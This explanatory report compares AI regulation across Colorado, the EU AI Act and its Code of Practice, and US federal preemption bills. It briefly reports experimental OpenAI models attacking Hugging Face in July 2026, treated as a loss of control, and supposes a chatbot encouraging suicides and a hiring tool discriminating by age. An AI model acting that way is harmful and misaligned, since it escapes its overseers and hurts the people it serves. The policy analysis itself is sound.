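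If the tool recorded 3 years of experience when she had 13, she can have the figure corrected and ask for a human to reconsider. She cannot demand a correction of the score itself, because the act excludes opinions, predictions and scores. If the employer ignores her, she cannot sue under SB 26-189, but she can complain to the Attorney General. The court order may prevent any action on a violation from March.

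A discrimination claim is more promising and does not depend on SB 26-189. She can file a charge with the Colorado Civil Rights Division under the state's Anti-Discrimination Act, or with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, and later go to court. The explanation she received would help, because rejected applicants usually haven't known that a tool was involved or who made it.

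She still has to show that age mattered. One rejection proves very little, so she would need the tool's results for many applicants, which she could normally get only by suing. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that outside applicants, unlike current employees, cannot bring age claims based on disparate impact alone. The California judge in the Workday case allowed such claims to go forward. The same judge had ruled in July 2024 that a software vendor can be liable as an agent of the employers that use its product.

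If the tool had disfavored her because of her sex, the federal law would be clearer, since Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers disparate impact on applicants. But the government is less likely to bring the case for her, because in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement the lowest possible priority. The order did not change the statute, so she can still sue, at her own expense or with a lawyer who expects to be paid from the winnings.

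For decades, people refused a loan have had a stronger right to an explanation. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give the specific reasons for a refusal on request, even if they use an algorithm. It also forbids discrimination and lets applicants sue. Colorado's new law accepts a lender's federal notice if it also includes what the state requires, which may be only a line disclosing the use of an automated system and instructions for getting more information.

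## The EU AI Act's wider list of harms

Colorado's drafters borrowed the category of high-risk AI systems from the European Union's AI Act, which also has rules for the models most likely to contribute to a catastrophe. One European law therefore covers what US states have put in separate laws. The Act's definitions of harm are far wider than California's, but the official guidance for frontier developers concentrates on a short list of dangers similar to the American list.

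### Bans, high-risk uses and general-purpose models

The Act bans a few practices outright. For example, a company may not use AI to infer its employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It also may not use AI to exploit a person's age or disability to change their behavior in a way that is likely to cause even one person significant harm.

A longer list of uses is legal but high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and some kinds of policing. AI used as a safety component in regulated products, such as toys and elevators, can also be high-risk. Companies that sell high-risk systems must manage the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, check their data for bias, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Businesses that use these systems have lighter duties, such as telling job applicants about them.

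The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Every developer must document its model and publish a summary of the training data. If a model has systemic risk, the developer must also test it, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below that threshold, based partly on how many people and businesses use it. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, give the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Judging by the company's statements, developing R1 took too little computing power to meet the threshold, but the Commission could still designate it.

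### Definitions without a number

The Act's preamble, as published by the Council of the EU, describes harm as "material or immaterial, including physical, psychological, societal or economic harm". SB 53 counts only deaths, serious injuries and property loss.

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model, and it must have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the model's reach or from its effects on "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole".

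A serious incident is an event in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the following:

- A death or serious harm to someone's health.
- A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- A breach of EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights".
- Serious harm to property or the environment.

Neither definition sets a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage. In the earlier example of 200 suicides after separate chatbot conversations, each death could be a serious incident by itself, so nobody in Europe would need to add them up. The developer could still deny that the chatbot had led to any of them, so disputes would probably be more about causation than the size of the harm.

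The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are on the market, so it arguably did not cover the experimental OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. California's SB 53 is broader in this respect because it covers a developer's own use of an unreleased model.

### The four risks in the Code of Practice

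The Act does not explain in detail how a developer should assess systemic risk. The Commission appointed independent experts to write a Code of Practice, and about 1,000 participants commented on the drafts. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. Most of the largest Western developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

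Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the text of that chapter, specify four risks that every signatory must treat as systemic:

- Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
- Help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
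- Harmful manipulation, meaning the "strategic distortion" of the beliefs or behavior of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

All of the Code's categories except manipulation resemble the conduct that SB 53 lists. The Code's cyberattack category is wider than SB 53's because it includes models that make attacks easier for human criminals.

For each specified risk, a signatory must work out how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the danger and decide whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the signatory must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. SB 53 requires a company only to describe its approach and follow it. But signatories write their own criteria for what is acceptable, which narrows the difference.

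Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They start with risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Samwald and colleagues give examples to consider, including risks to non-discrimination, privacy, public mental health and democratic processes. Signatories then use the Act's definition to decide which of these risks are systemic.

Suppose a developer finds that its newest model ranks older applicants slightly below younger ones, as its previous models did. The developer must consider discrimination, but it can conclude that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models and assess it no further. Before releasing the model, it must send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, a report explaining how it identified the systemic risks. The AI Office can then challenge the developer's conclusion,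 whereas California's state agencies would have no such conclusion to challenge.

The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. According to the law firm BCLP, developers have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. They have 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report a breach of fundamental-rights law. If spies stole a model's parameters but had not yet hurt anyone, a signatory would probably have five days to report the theft, while the three US state laws would not yet require a report.

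### How discrimination left the compulsory list

Earlier drafts of the Code treated discrimination the same way as weapons risks. The second draft, from December 2024, required developers to assess "large-scale illegal discrimination" alongside the other selected risks, according to MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*.

In comments on the first draft, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, objected that the list favored theoretical dangers over well-documented harms. CDT (2024) also argued that a "large-scale" test would disadvantage small minorities. A tool that rejected every applicant from an ethnic group of 20,000 people would still affect few people in total.

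The third draft, which the Commission published on 11 March 2025, moved discrimination to a list of optional risks that also included risks to privacy and freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material and threats to democratic processes. Only the four risks in the final Code remained compulsory.

The drafters gave several reasons for making some risks optional. They read the definition of systemic risk literally, as covering only risks that arise from capabilities unique to the most advanced models. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) quotes them as writing that the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". Those laws included the EU's data protection regulation and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Another reason was convenience, since many companies already had safety frameworks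 built around risks similar to the mandatory ones.

In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to the Commission, the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and other groups replied that existing company frameworks were a poor guide, because only one of those the drafters had cited seriously addressed human rights or child sexual abuse material, and Meta's and Google's left out bias. The groups also argued that bias comes partly from how a developer trains a model, so companies that build products on the model cannot deal with it alone.

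Several politicians who negotiated the Act also wrote to the Commission to reject the narrow reading. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, the negotiators held that systemic risks can come from a model's wide use as well as from its most advanced abilities.

### Is bias a risk of the most advanced models?

Both sides can find support in the definition. *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* identifies two possible interpretations of it, which differ over where a risk must come from and how far its effects must extend.

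The drafters' interpretation fits the definition's wording better. The definition requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and it mentions reach and fundamental rights only when it describes the risk's impact. The critics have the stronger argument about the Act as a whole. The Commission can designate a model because it has millions of users, and it would be odd if the developer then had no duty to assess the risks that come from that reach. The Act's preamble also gives discriminatory content and harmful bias as examples of systemic risk, although a preamble cannot override the articles.

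If a risk must be specific to advanced models, it matters whether bias increases with model size. CDT cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a review of how three areas of EU law use the term "systemic risk", reports mixed evidence. Additional training can reduce openly expressed bias in large models, but implicit bias, such as associating a group with lower-status jobs, seems to increase with size in at least two families of models. The review concludes that large-scale discrimination counts as systemic risk, mainly because people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more.

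That conclusion probably goes beyond the evidence. A bias that grows with size is greater in advanced models, but it is not specific to them if small models have it too. The definition treats wider use separately from capability. On this strict reading of "specific", though, help with cyberattacks would stop being a systemic risk once small models could give it. The Code avoids this problem for the four specified risks by requiring signatories to assess them in every case.

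The review's example of false statements, or "hallucinations", shows how much the test can exclude. Newer models make fewer of them, and in one study the review cites, the hallucination rate was 40 percent for GPT-3.5 and 29 percent for GPT-4. Because the problem is worse in older models, it is hard to call it specific to the newest ones, even though false statements from a popular model may reach far more people.

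The same difficulty arises with a slower kind of harm. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) considers models that slant the messages they help people write, and concludes that this would probably not be a systemic risk under the Act. The slant could count as harmful manipulation under the Code if a developer introduced it deliberately to influence an election, but an accidental slant is hard to describe as a "strategic distortion", even if it affects millions of messages.

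The final Code gave the critics part of what they wanted. It did not return discrimination to the compulsory list, but it dropped the word "optional" and requires signatories to take non-discrimination into account when they look for systemic risks. It also names discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk. A developer can still decide, however, that a particular bias does not meet the definition of systemic risk.

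### The hiring tool under the Act

SB 53 required nobody to look for bias in the hiring tool from the earlier example, which rejected 40,000 people because of their age or a disability. The EU AI Act divides that responsibility among the companies involved.

The recruitment software company that built the tool on a frontier model has the main duties, because ranking applicants is a high-risk use. It must identify the risk of discrimination, test the tool and reduce the risk. A proper test would probably compare the scores of older and younger applicants with similar records. An employer that buys the tool must assign someone to oversee it and tell applicants it is in use. If the tool significantly affected a rejection, the applicant can ask the employer for an explanation.

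CDT argues that these duties are weaker than they appear. A seller has to address only risks it can reasonably reduce through its system's design or technical information. CDT contends that redesigning the hiring tool is unlikely to remove bias that comes from the underlying model. This is too pessimistic, because the recruitment company could strip birth dates and graduation years from résumés before the model processes them, or switch to a less biased model. But the company cannot examine the frontier developer's training data, and a subtle bias may survive these changes.

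CDT is right that another safeguard, an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, would not apply to an ordinary private employer. The Act requires this assessment only from public bodies, private providers of public services, and businesses that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance.

The 40,000 rejections could also be serious incidents. EU law has prohibited age and disability discrimination in employment since 2000, so one unlawful rejection could breach a law that protects fundamental rights. The recruitment company would have to report it to the authorities. The frontier developer might have to report it too, although it could argue that the customer's product caused the breach. A developer could therefore have to report the effects of a bias that it had no duty to test for before release.

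### The weapon under the Act

In the other example, a user of the same model released a pathogen that killed 200 people. The high-risk rules do not cover this case, because answering biology questions is not on the list of high-risk uses. The rules on systemic risk do cover it.

Under the Code, the developer should have tested whether the model could help with such a weapon and, if the danger was unacceptable, withheld the model or added safeguards. Even if the developer had fully complied with SB 53, the Commission could argue that the safeguards were inadequate, because the Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risk as well as describe it.

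The maximum fine is also much higher than under SB 53. The Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum is $150 million, compared with SB 53's $1 million per violation.

SB 53 excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form. The Act has no such exclusion, but it requires a risk to be specific to advanced capabilities, which has a similar effect. A model adds little systemic risk if it only provides information that anyone could already get from older models. Both laws therefore focus on the danger that a new model adds.

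| | Biased hiring tool | Help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| California: model developer | No duty to assess or report the bias | Must describe its approach, follow it and report the attack |
| EU: model developer | Must consider discrimination but may find that it is not systemic | Must assess and mitigate the risk |
| EU: company that sells the product | Must manage the risk of discrimination, from December 2027 | No specific duty for a general chatbot |
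| Smallest harm that must be reported in the EU | One breach of discrimination law | One death |

### What applies so far

Most of the hiring tool's protections do not apply yet. The EU postponed the high-risk duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those duties were due to start. The duties for hiring and credit scoring now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for regulated products start in August 2028 instead of August 2027.

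| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original bans on prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
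| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Enforcement is much further along in the weapon case. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, access models and order recalls, powers that the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes. For now, an applicant rejected by a biased tool has to rely on older discrimination and data protection law. Some sellers may escape the new duties even after December 2027, because the duties normally apply to a tool already on sale then only if its design later changes significantly.

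It is too early to judge how firmly the Commission will use its powers. When the Code came out, its chairs urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They also warned, in a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier. They named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models with systemic risk. All three came out before August 2025, so their developers have until August 2027 to make them comply with the Act.

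The Omnibus also widened the Act by adding the ban on intimate images, which has no minimum number of victims. It loosened the Act by extending some exemptions for small companies to somewhat larger ones and simplifying registration for certain systems, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The amended text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* gives the Commission until August 2027 to specify where it will limit high-risk duties because other product laws already give equal protection.

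### What breadth has cost

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. If the new dates hold, its rules on hiring will start more than six and a half years later. SB 53's first duties began about a year after the bill was introduced. The length of Europe's list of harms might seem to explain the slower pace, particularly since Colorado's discrimination law also missed its start dates.

The evidence for that explanation is mixed. The Act's bans, which cover discrimination and manipulation, took effect on schedule. The high-risk duties fell behind largely because they depend on technical standards for tasks such as testing a system's accuracy or managing its data. The European standards bodies did not finish these standards in time, and the Commission cited the missing standards when it proposed the delay in November 2025. Illinois's ban on discriminatory AI in employment avoided this problem.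 Legislators can therefore cover discrimination without a long delay if they forbid a result instead of prescribing a process, although companies must then work out for themselves how to comply.

The clearer drawback of a broad list is uncertainty. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act makes uncertainty part of the law instead of resolving it, because systemic risk is a flexible category with limits nobody knows in advance. A company that assesses too little risks a fine, and one that assesses every possible effect on society may spend its testing budget on remote concerns. California's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage are arbitrary, but a developer can at least tell that a biased hiring tool does not meet them.

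Some critics find the Code too complicated even in its narrower form. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, called parts of that draft inflexible and beyond what the Act requires, and warned that they would use up limited resources for risk management. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the same draft, Hugging Face objected that the selected risks would shut out smaller developers and researchers. Those risks were the ones on the short compulsory list, so a narrow law can also be expensive. Testing a model for help with biological weapons takes rare expertise, while comparing a hiring tool's scores for two groups of applicants is fairly cheap.

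The number of companies covered matters as much as the number of harms. The Code's chairs wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or find a better test. They also wanted the Commission to state that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to frontier capabilities, which would confirm their position in the dispute over discrimination.

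Defenders of a broad list of harms argue that regulation should start with the developer of a widely used model. The Ada Lovelace Institute compares a general-purpose model to a car engine. Regulators set safety standards for the engine instead of separately certifying each vehicle that contains it. The comparison works well for a defect that carries over from the model into products built on it, such as a tendency to mark down one dialect, but less well for a hiring tool, where the employer's job criteria and cutoff can create a bias that the developer could not have foreseen.

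The review of EU law on systemic risk would go further and stop limiting the definition to the most advanced models. It would also drop the requirement of an impact on the EU market, arguing that harm to rights and democracy should count even without an economic effect. These changes would settle the dispute over discrimination and bring false statements within the Act. But they would also make it harder to distinguish a systemic risk from an ordinary defect, and the Commission would have to decide how many people a biased or inaccurate model must affect before the duties apply.

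## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

In 2025 and 2026, the Trump administration and members of Congress tried several times to preempt state AI laws, meaning to override them with federal law. The administration focused on Colorado's discrimination law. The leading bill in Congress would instead displace state duties on catastrophic risk and leave most discrimination law in place.

### The ten-year moratorium

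In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The last category included programs that produce a score or recommendation to guide a human decision, so the ban would have blocked enforcement of Colorado's 2024 law before it took effect. It would also have blocked enforcement of any state law on catastrophic risk, although no state had enacted one yet.

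In the Senate, Republicans Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version that exempted some laws protecting children and performers. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal and moved to strike the whole provision, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025.

The vote margin overstates the opposition to preemption. Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it after the compromise collapsed. Blackburn's main concern was the exploitation of children and artists, so the vote is poor evidence of what senators thought about laws on discrimination or catastrophic harm.

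### What the executive order kept and dropped

Later in 2025, House Republican leaders tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defense bill. President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the order directed federal agencies to pressure the states. It told the Attorney General to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the federal broadband program's money, as Broadband Breakfast reported.

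A draft of the order, leaked in November, criticized both Colorado's law and SB 53, which it called a burdensome disclosure law based on speculation about catastrophic risk. The signed order named only Colorado's law and claimed that the law's ban on algorithmic discrimination might "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

The reason for dropping SB 53 is unclear. The order directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. SB 53 consists mostly of disclosure duties, so either instruction could still lead to a challenge.

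In practice, Colorado came first, when the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit in April 2026.

### The White House and Utah's frontier bill

Two months earlier, the White House had opposed Utah's HB 286, a frontier safety bill sponsored by Representative Fiefia, a Republican. The bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans, required all covered incidents to be reported to a state office within 15 days, and given whistleblowers a right to sue. It would also have required child protection plans for widely used chatbots.

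On 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast, which cited the technology site The Next Web. The opposition is hard to reconcile with the executive order, which had directed officials drafting a federal law to leave child safety to the states. It is unclear from the published quotations which part of the bill the White House disliked. The objection probably extended to the safety plans, since "unfixable" suggests that dropping one provision would not have been enough.

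The letter probably contributed to the bill's failure in the Senate, because a House committee had earlier approved the bill without dissent. Keith reported that Fiefia withdrew it and plans to bring it back in the next session. In June, after opposing the White House, he won the Republican primary against a sitting state senator with 69.5 percent of the vote.

### The March framework and the FTC's theory

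The White House's legislative framework of 20 March 2026 asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It recommended that Congress stop states from regulating the development of AI models, which would displace most of SB 53. It also recommended that states not burden the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it, but that they keep their general laws on matters such as fraud and child protection.

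Under the recommendation about lawful uses, a state could still punish an employer that rejects people because of their age, since that is illegal with or without AI. But Congress could treat a duty to assess a hiring tool every year, or to tell applicants about it, as a burden on a lawful activity, because the duty applies only when the employer uses AI.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 on 1 July to seek comment on a proposed policy statement that Executive Order 14365 had requested. The FTC enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. The executive order's theory is that a state law requiring a company to alter a model's truthful outputs forces the company to deceive its customers, so it cannot obey both laws and the federal one prevails. The proposed statement concluded that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal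 regulatory scheme".

The theory has a weak step, because a company that adjusts a score could avoid deceiving people by telling them about the adjustment. It is also hard to say what would count as a false output in hiring. A ranking of applicants is a recommendation, and an employer that stops penalizing gaps in employment has changed its criteria without saying anything false.

A policy statement also lacks the force of law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's claim, in the preamble to a regulation, that federal law preempted state lawsuits over drug warnings. Courts have let valid FTC regulations override conflicting state rules, but the FTC had not proposed a regulation. EPIC went somewhat too far when it argued in its comments that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law at all.

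Colorado had also replaced its law seven weeks before the vote. The theory hardly applies to the new act, which does not make companies change what their tools produce, or to the frontier laws, which mostly require disclosure.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

According to LawAI, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a preemption bill before he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) explains that the draft would have blocked for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but would have kept general laws and state authority over deployed models.

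The line between development and use would have affected both kinds of law. A state could have regulated an employer's hiring tool, but probably could not have required the developer of the underlying model to test it for bias before release. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office also expected the preemption to cover a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

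On 16 June, 203 state legislators, including Fiefia, asked Congress to remove the preemption clause. They included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called restricting state lawmakers "a generational mistake".

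The sponsors then moved the safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), and narrowed its preemption clause. ARI's response, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), was milder this time. However, the July bill is worse for the states in one respect, because its preemption clause has no expiry date.

### What the FRONTIER Act counts as a catastrophe

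The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk in almost the same way as California's law, with the same casualty and damage figures, single-incident clause and exclusions.

SB 53 covers help with weapons only if it is expert-level, while the federal bill covers any help that is not publicly available and adds "cyber weapon" to the list of weapons. The federal bill would therefore probably cover the earlier example of a gang that directs a model step by step in an attack on a power grid, which SB 53 excludes because people supervised the model. But the federal bill does not define "cyber weapon".

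The bill would also require more reports than the states do. The states' laws treat the theft or escape of a model as a critical safety incident only if the model has killed or injured someone. The bill drops that condition, so OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face as a loss of control.

Its requirements go beyond disclosure. The Commerce Department would set minimum standards for safety frameworks, and the largest developers would have to hire a federally licensed assessor, called an independent verification organization, to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. An Illinois auditor checks only whether a company followed its own plan. The federal test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a company could defend a fairly dangerous model by showing that it was very useful.

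The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The fine for breaking most of the bill's rules would be up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A month-long breach could therefore cost about $30 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million.

None of these powers applies to harm spread across many separate incidents. The Secretary could not suspend a chatbot for encouraging 200 suicides in separate conversations, because no single incident would meet the definition. The Commerce Department could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds that determine which companies the bill covers, but it could not lower them or change the definition of harm.

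### What section 9(b) would displace

Section 9(b) would bar states and cities from adopting or enforcing rules that place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Trahan's office says it is meant to displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. California might argue that SB 53's duties are not "new" because they took effect before Congress acted, though the sponsors' summary would count against that argument.

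Section 9(c) lists what states may still do:

- Enforce general laws that do not target AI developers.
- Regulate the businesses and people who use AI, including through civil rights and consumer protection law, provided the rules place no substantive obligations on developers for building, testing or releasing models.
- Protect minors from harm caused by the use of AI.
- Set rules for state governments' own purchase and use of AI.

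The table applies the section to rules discussed so far and to two invented ones.

| State rule | Effect of the bill as introduced |
|---|---|
| Safety plans and incident reports in California, New York and Illinois | Displaced |
| Illinois's annual audit | Displaced |
| SB 53's whistleblower protections | Probably kept |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI under older statutes | Kept |
| Colorado's notices and explanations | Kept |
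| Child protection plans like Utah's | Kept |
| Invented: chatbot developers must report adult users' suicides | Disputed |
| Invented: makers of small biological design tools must publish safety plans | Disputed |

The bill's narrow definition of catastrophic risk limits its preemption of state law as well as the federal duties. Section 9 uses that definition to describe the areas of transparency and auditing it preempts, so a state could still require a frontier developer to publish the results of bias tests. Even Colorado's original duty of reasonable care would have survived. California's law on training data would probably survive too, because the bill preempts requirements to disclose information about training only if they relate to catastrophic risks.

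Incident reporting is the exception, because that area includes "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and lists the "material failure of a safety mitigation" as an example, with no minimum harm. If a chatbot's safeguards failed and an adult user killed himself, a developer could argue that a state may not require it to report the death. The state could reply that the area's heading refers to frontier AI and that its other clauses concern catastrophic harm. If the user was 17, the exception for minors would allow the state to require the report.

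The rule on small biological tools is disputed for a different reason. The bill sets no minimum size for developers, and section 9 refers to "an AI model" of any kind, so the ban on state duties seems to protect companies that have no federal duties. But the definition of catastrophic risk mentions only frontier models. A state could argue that a small tool cannot pose a "catastrophic risk" and that section 9 therefore does not cover the state's rule. Drafters could remove the doubt by limiting the ban to companies that have federal duties.

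The preemption would take effect on enactment, but developers would have up to a year after that, and sometimes longer, to publish a federal framework. A company that complies with SB 53 today could drop its California framework the day the bill became law and have no framework duty until the federal one began. In a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces, one of the bill's endorsers asked that state laws stand until "their federal replacements are ready".

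### From a ceiling to a floor

As introduced, section 9(b) would set a ceiling, barring states from going further than Congress in the three areas. On 19 November 2026, sixteen days after the midterm elections, Trahan published an outline that would change this to floor preemption. It would override weaker state laws "to create a federal floor", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and leave more protective ones in force. No bill text had followed by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues noted a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

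It is often hard to say which of two laws is more protective, because each may cover companies that the other does not. A company with $2 billion in annual revenue that spent $800 million on AI over three years would be a large frontier developer under California's SB 53, but not under the federal bill as introduced, which requires at least $1 billion of AI spending over that period. A start-up that earned $100 million and spent $3 billion over the same three years would be a large developer under the federal bill but not under SB 53.

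If courts compared the state and federal laws as a whole, one would give way even where it was stronger. If they compared individual provisions, SB 53's revenue test could survive alongside the federal test, and companies would have to follow the stricter parts of each law. The second approach is better for safety but gives the industry less of the uniformity it wants. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the December panel that the real question was whether there would be "a harmonized national approach". Alan Butler of EPIC proposed that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them, leaving ordinary preemption to resolve direct conflicts.

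For discrimination law the change matters much less. The bill as introduced already left almost all of it to the states.

### Why the two kinds of law fared differently

| Federal step | State laws on catastrophe | State laws on discrimination | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Blocked | Blocked | Removed by the Senate |
| Executive Order 14365 | Not named, but disclosure duties exposed | Colorado's law named | No court ruling |
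| White House framework | Mostly blocked | Duties specific to AI limited | No statute |
| FTC statement | Theory hard to apply | Colorado's law used as the example | Still a proposal |
| June discussion draft | Blocked for three years | Blocked for developers before release, kept for users | Superseded |
| FRONTIER Act | Displaced and replaced | Mostly kept | In committee |
| Trahan's outline | Only weaker laws displaced | Mostly kept | No bill text |

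Part of the difference comes from what each federal actor offered to replace the state laws. Trahan's office says that the FRONTIER Act "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies", meaning that Congress would override only the kinds of state duties it replaces. The bill has federal rules on catastrophe but none on discrimination, so it leaves discrimination to the states. The executive order was directed against the aim of Colorado's law and offered no replacement for its protections.

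**Partisan views of discrimination law** best explain the order's objection to Colorado's law. The administration had already told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases the lowest priority, and in court the Justice Department attacked the law as race-conscious. The order's complaint about false results rests on the same idea, that correcting for unequal outcomes distorts the truth. But these views explain only why the administration targeted Colorado. The White House also fought Utah's bill, which dealt with catastrophic risks and child safety, and nearly half of the legislators who signed the June letter against preemption were Republicans.

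Industry support made a clearer difference in the states than in Washington. Anthropic backed SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI backed Illinois's SB 315, while xAI sued Colorado. In Congress, Saxena reported, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure, transparency and outside audits. But companies can support a rule and still want Congress to take it over. The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the June draft, which would have copied much of the state frontier laws and then blocked them. Industry support also did not protect SB 53 from the White House. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that suited it, a month before the leaked draft attacked the law.

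**The cost of compliance** should make discrimination laws more controversial than frontier laws, because they apply to thousands of employers, lenders and landlords, while frontier laws apply to a handful of developers. The industry's main figure is an estimate by CCIA's chief economist that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and does not distinguish between kinds of state law. Cost is also a poor justification for the FRONTIER Act, which would remove three nearly identical laws that affect a few rich companies and keep the varied rules on use that Schruers says weigh most on small businesses. A better justification is that a model released in one state is available in all of them, so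 a catastrophe is a national problem in a way that one employer's hiring is not.

The incidents of 2026 strengthened the case for federal rules on catastrophe. According to LawAI, Trahan wrote that the announcement of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model moved her to support the June draft. The attack on Hugging Face probably influenced the FRONTIER Act less than one might infer from the dates. Congress received the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, but Trahan's summary of the bill is dated the day of the disclosure, and most of the text comes from the June draft. The attack did prompt Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown of the most powerful systems. However, Lieu's bill might not have covered the attack, because it excludes events during structured testing and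 systems that a company has not offered to others. These incidents cannot explain the executive order's treatment of SB 53, which came months earlier.

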